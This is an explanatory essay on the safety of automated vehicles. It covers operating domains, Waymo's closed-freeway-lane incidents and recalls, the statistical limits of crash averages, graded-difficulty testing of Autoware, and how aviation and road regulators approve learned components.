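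The system can wait because the recovery manoeuvre is quick and predictable. An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses about 135 metres of height in a 5 G pull-up, plus whatever it loses while rolling upright. If the system activated one second earlier, it would intervene 100 metres higher and interrupt many more deliberate low passes.

By 2019, the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven F-16s. In one 2016 case, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a steep dive while the instructor shouted over the radio. Recovery from a dive while the pilot is unconscious is strong evidence that the intervention prevented a crash, which is usually hard to show. The total excludes the system's failures and needless activations. The system also cannot help if the terrain map is wrong or the aircraft is too slow to pull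 up.

Cars have no manoeuvre as reliably safe. The air above a diving aircraft is usually empty, while a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind and one that swerves may hit someone else. Detecting the danger is also harder for a car, because other road users move while the ground stays where the map shows it. A car that relies on cameras has to detect other road users with the same cameras that fog or glare has degraded.

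## Setting and widening the conditions in which a system may operate

A car whose cameras fail in fog can still be safe if its operator keeps it off the road in fog. An automated system's *operating domain* is the conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and airspace, in which its developers designed it to work and regulators allow it to operate. Engineers usually call this the operational design domain, or ODD.

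The system and its surroundings determine the safe envelope, and people choose an operating domain that should lie inside it. Developers and regulators can mistakenly make the domain too wide, and a system can leave its domain without detecting that it has.

### How ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera missing a pale truck against a bright sky. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples in the table are illustrative.

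| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at red lights, and thousands of tests confirm it | Developers have found that the car drives past signs closing a ramp |
| Unknown | The car would avoid a loose horse, but nobody has tested this | The car would drive between cones that close a lane, but nobody has found out |

Tests, analysis and incidents on the road reveal scenarios that developers didn't know about. If a scenario is hazardous, developers can remove the hazard by improving the system or by keeping the system out of that scenario. The second option protects people just as well but doesn't make the car more capable.

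A scenario can also become hazardous again when the software or the road changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. It covers only software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the problem.

Developers can estimate how often a fleet will meet an unknown hazard, even though they can't list those hazards in advance. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, that uses the number of events seen only once. If a fleet has recorded 500 unusual events and 20 of them were the only one of their kind, about 20/500, or 4%, of future unusual events should be of a kind the fleet has never met. This assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so the estimate is least reliable just after a company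 adds a new type of road.

### What a written domain leaves out

In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operating domain for Waymo. The expansion added parts of northern and southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento, according to a Waymo filing that shows the northern part on a shaded map. Such a map defines which roads the cars may use, but it can't show recent changes to those roads, such as a lane closed for construction the night before.

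A longer description helps only up to a point. A developer who divides ten conditions, such as rain, light and traffic, into five levels each gets almost 10 million combinations. The developer can test only a small share of them, and may have left out a condition that matters.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives the road's speed limit as 40 mph. An operating domain that included rain and 40 mph roads would have allowed this trip unless it also excluded standing water. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars the following month.

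If the description of a car's operating conditions excludes flooded roads or closed lanes, the car must also be able to recognise them. A car that can't tell a closed lane from an open one will break the rule without detecting it.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo offered driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the closures as planned and says a Waymo safety committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April.

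On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco area drove between cones that closed freeway lanes, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo then paused its freeway rides. In June it recalled 3,871 cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents before the recall. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, and the cars kept working on other streets.

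According to the recall report, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall, gives 16 June as the start of the software update. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year.

Waymo cars then began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on another freeway tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

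On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applied to both Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the Burlingame incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

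Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, although the order applied only in California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Before driverless rides can resume in California, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV gave no date for a decision.

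On 19 November, Waymo filed two further recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. By 30 November Waymo still had no software fix for this, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

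### A good average with a poorly known limit

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter reports a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

These figures and the DMV's finding can both be right. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so those incidents don't add to a count of crashes. Even if a few had ended in a crash, the average would hardly have changed.

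Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and automated cars have 18 over the same distance. Suppose also that 1,000 of the automated miles are in closed lanes, where each mile is 1,000 times as dangerous as an average mile of human driving. We would expect one crash in those 1,000 miles. If the original 18 did not include it, the total would rise to 19 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. The average would still be excellent, but a road worker could learn almost nothing from it about the danger from a car that enters the closure.

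The absence of crashes in closed lanes is weak evidence that entering them is safe. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision (13 in spring and 11 in autumn) rule out only a collision risk above about 12% per entry. The evidence may be even weaker, because at least 15 of the entries happened on three days, and cars that enter the same closure under the same conditions are not independent tests.

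The average crash rate also depends on which roads a company includes. If Waymo stays off freeways, its cars will have no freeway crashes, but they will not have become better at driving on freeways. A crash rate is therefore good evidence of how safely a fleet has driven within its domain, but much weaker evidence of how safely it would drive in a larger one.

### Whether a fix teaches the limit or the last example

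Human drivers mostly have to learn from their own mistakes. A fleet of autonomous cars can learn much faster, because a single update can pass a lesson from one car to all the others. But cars with the same software also share the same weaknesses, so several can make the same error on the same day, as they did in Phoenix and San Francisco.

The June update does not appear to have enabled Waymo's cars to recognise closed lanes in general. The cars had 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. This comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, the number of closures the cars met in each period is unknown, and freeway driving may have been more widespread in one period. The update could have substantially reduced the risk per closure, but the later incidents show that some risk remained.

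The causes in the June report suggest why a narrow fix might fail. Training on more images of cones and signs could help a car recognise a closure, but it won't stop a car that already recognises the closure from entering to avoid another vehicle. Developers have to fix both problems and test situations in which they occur together.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses, and in December 2025 it recalled its cars because they could pass stopped buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

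That finding shows that the remedy was incomplete, but it may still have had some effect. The software named in the recall was in use for only about 11 weeks before the update, while NHTSA opened its query about a year after the update. If the update had halved the number of incidents per week, about 70% of the incidents would still have happened after it, or somewhat fewer allowing for school holidays. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update.

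A better test of a fix uses situations that played no part in designing it. For example, if engineers develop an update from the Phoenix ramp closures, they could test it on lanes closed with cones in San Francisco and on closures laid out by people who have not seen the training data. If the car avoids the Phoenix closures but enters the others, it has not learned the general limit that closed lanes are off-limits.

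### Widening in stages or proving competence first

The strongest argument for widening a domain in stages is that some hazards appear only in real traffic. Developers can't simulate a situation that nobody has thought of, so they have to send a few cars somewhere new and use what they learn to prepare the rest. Delay can also lead to deaths and injuries. In the earlier example, 100 million miles of automated driving would have 82 fewer injury crashes than the same distance driven by people. If those figures held on the new roads, and the rides replaced human driving, waiting for more proof would lead to injuries that the cars could have prevented.

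The strongest argument for demanding proof of safety first is that some of the people at risk can't opt out. Unlike passengers, who can choose not to take a robotaxi, road workers have no control over which cars drive into a closed lane. The argument is especially strong when the hazard is foreseeable. Freeway construction is common, and the Phoenix closures had been planned, so Waymo didn't need a large driverless fleet to learn that its cars would encounter them.

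Staged expansion also works best when performance declines gradually near the limit, as the damping did in the X-56A flutter tests. But a car may drive smoothly up to and through a closed lane, so its steering and braking don't show that it has crossed the limit. In that case, a small expansion without an incident is much weaker evidence that the next one will be safe.

It is better to use the two approaches for different hazards. Before a company sends its cars out without a driver, it should prove that they can handle foreseeable hazards that could kill people outside the car. It can then expand in stages to find hazards nobody foresaw. Freeway driving with trained specialists exposes the cars to real closures while someone can still intervene, although a specialist may respond late after many hours of uneventful driving.

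Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures. If most of those closures were large and well lit, the risk of entering poorly marked ones could still be high. The evidence should therefore include enough closures of each important kind. Any encounter in which a specialist had to intervene should count as a possible failure.

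### Testing by graded difficulty

An outside tester can choose difficult cases instead of waiting for the fleet to encounter them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that many researchers use. They tested it for urban driving with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. The October 2026 assessment consisted of a driving test with set situations and a simulation of complete trips.

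The driving test covered 14 abilities, including following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for pedestrians. To decide how difficult to make the test of a car cutting in ahead, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. They calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers braked.

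| Difficulty | How the required braking compares with human braking |
|---|---|
| Trivial | At least 80% of human drivers braked harder |
| Low | Between 10% and 80% braked harder |
| Medium | Between 1% and 10% braked harder |
| High | Fewer than 1% braked harder |
| Infeasible | Harder than any human braking in the data |

The researchers used cases of low, medium and high difficulty, with more from the high group, and ran each case three times. The software failed the test of an ability if it had a collision in any run. Passing cases across these levels is more informative than passing easy cases alone, and excluding infeasible cases avoids blaming the software for collisions that no driver could be expected to prevent.

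Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It failed the left turn across traffic, although it collided in only 2.6% of runs. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, it collided in 79% of runs. But it also overreacted to cars cutting in ahead in 81% of cases, so making the software more cautious everywhere would be a poor remedy.

For the simulated trips, the researchers filled a model of a test track with traffic based on real driving. They made dangerous behaviour by other vehicles more frequent and used importance sampling to correct for this when calculating the crash rate. After about 3,500 trips, they estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. To check the simulator, they compared its crash rate for human drivers with police data from Michigan, and the two were within 3% of each other.

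The trips also revealed failures that the researchers had not been looking for. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and got stuck, but only when another car was in a particular position. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. In other runs, Autoware did not slow down for cars that failed to yield to it, and hit them. In the terms of ISO 21448, the test turned unknown hazards into known ones, but only the developers could make them safe.

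The results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, because Autoware may perform much worse than they do. The researchers also gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so it did not have to find them with sensors. A car that relied on its sensors could therefore do worse, and this version of the test could not show whether it would recognise a construction zone.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a test track, using a dummy vehicle and a dummy child. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the system NHTSA is investigating for failures in poor visibility, passed all ten cases. The researchers describe this as a demonstration, not a full assessment. Even if the cases were a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A system that crashed in 2.6% of runs, as Autoware did on the left turn, would pass ten such runs about 77% of the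 time.

A similar test for closed freeway lanes would need a different measure of difficulty. How hard a vehicle must brake is a good measure when another car cuts in, but the main difficulty of a closure may be recognising it. Testers could begin with a complete line of cones and clear signs, then remove some cones, add glare, or have an officer give directions that contradict the signs. They could test human drivers on the same layouts to find out which ones it is reasonable to require an automated system to handle.

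### How aviation regulators propose to approve learned components

Aviation regulators want more of the evidence before a learned component enters service. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, set out its approach in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Under this approach, an applicant defines one operating domain for the whole system and another for the learned component, and shows that the training and test data cover the component's domain. The paper does not cover models that continue to learn in service.

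The system also has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution. Suppose a camera system that finds runways was trained on low sun in clear air and high sun in haze. Low sun and haze are each within the range of the training data, but their combination is new. Checking each range separately would miss this, while checking the distribution might catch it.

This approach would be harder to apply to a freeway closure. A closed lane can have the same surface, light, speed limit and traffic as an open one and differ only by a row of cones, so a general measure of novelty might classify the closed lane as familiar. The car would need a monitor designed for closures, and that monitor would need its own tests.

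In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which changes during use. It also proposes starting with uses where a failure would do less harm and building on that experience. The use of AI in aviation would also expand in stages, but the stages would depend on the consequences of failure as well as on the operating conditions.

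Neither of these 2024 documents is a binding approval rule. The FAA's roadmap is a plan for developing methods of assurance. In November 2025, EASA published a more detailed proposal for judging whether AI is trustworthy and opened it for comment until February 2026.

### Current road rules

American federal law does not require a regulator to approve driving software before it goes on the road. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, usually after something has gone wrong. States can require permits, and California revised its rules on 28 April 2026. A California State Assembly background paper (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

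California requires a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. At the 2013 American injury rate, human drivers would cause about 0.04 injuries in 50,000 miles, so this distance is far too short to establish a crash rate. It can reveal frequent problems, but a car might complete it without encountering a difficult road closure.

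The revised rules also add criteria for safety readiness, standards for remote staff and wider data reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that automated vehicles must leave and stay out of an area closed during a public safety emergency. This lets officials shrink the operating domain without waiting for the cars to recognise the danger. The same approach could work for planned roadworks if crews reported closures promptly and accurately, but a car would still have to recognise a closure that nobody had reported.

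Britain has chosen national authorisation. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Regulators will still have to decide whether a vehicle must meet that standard only on average or also in particular conditions, such as a closed lane at night.
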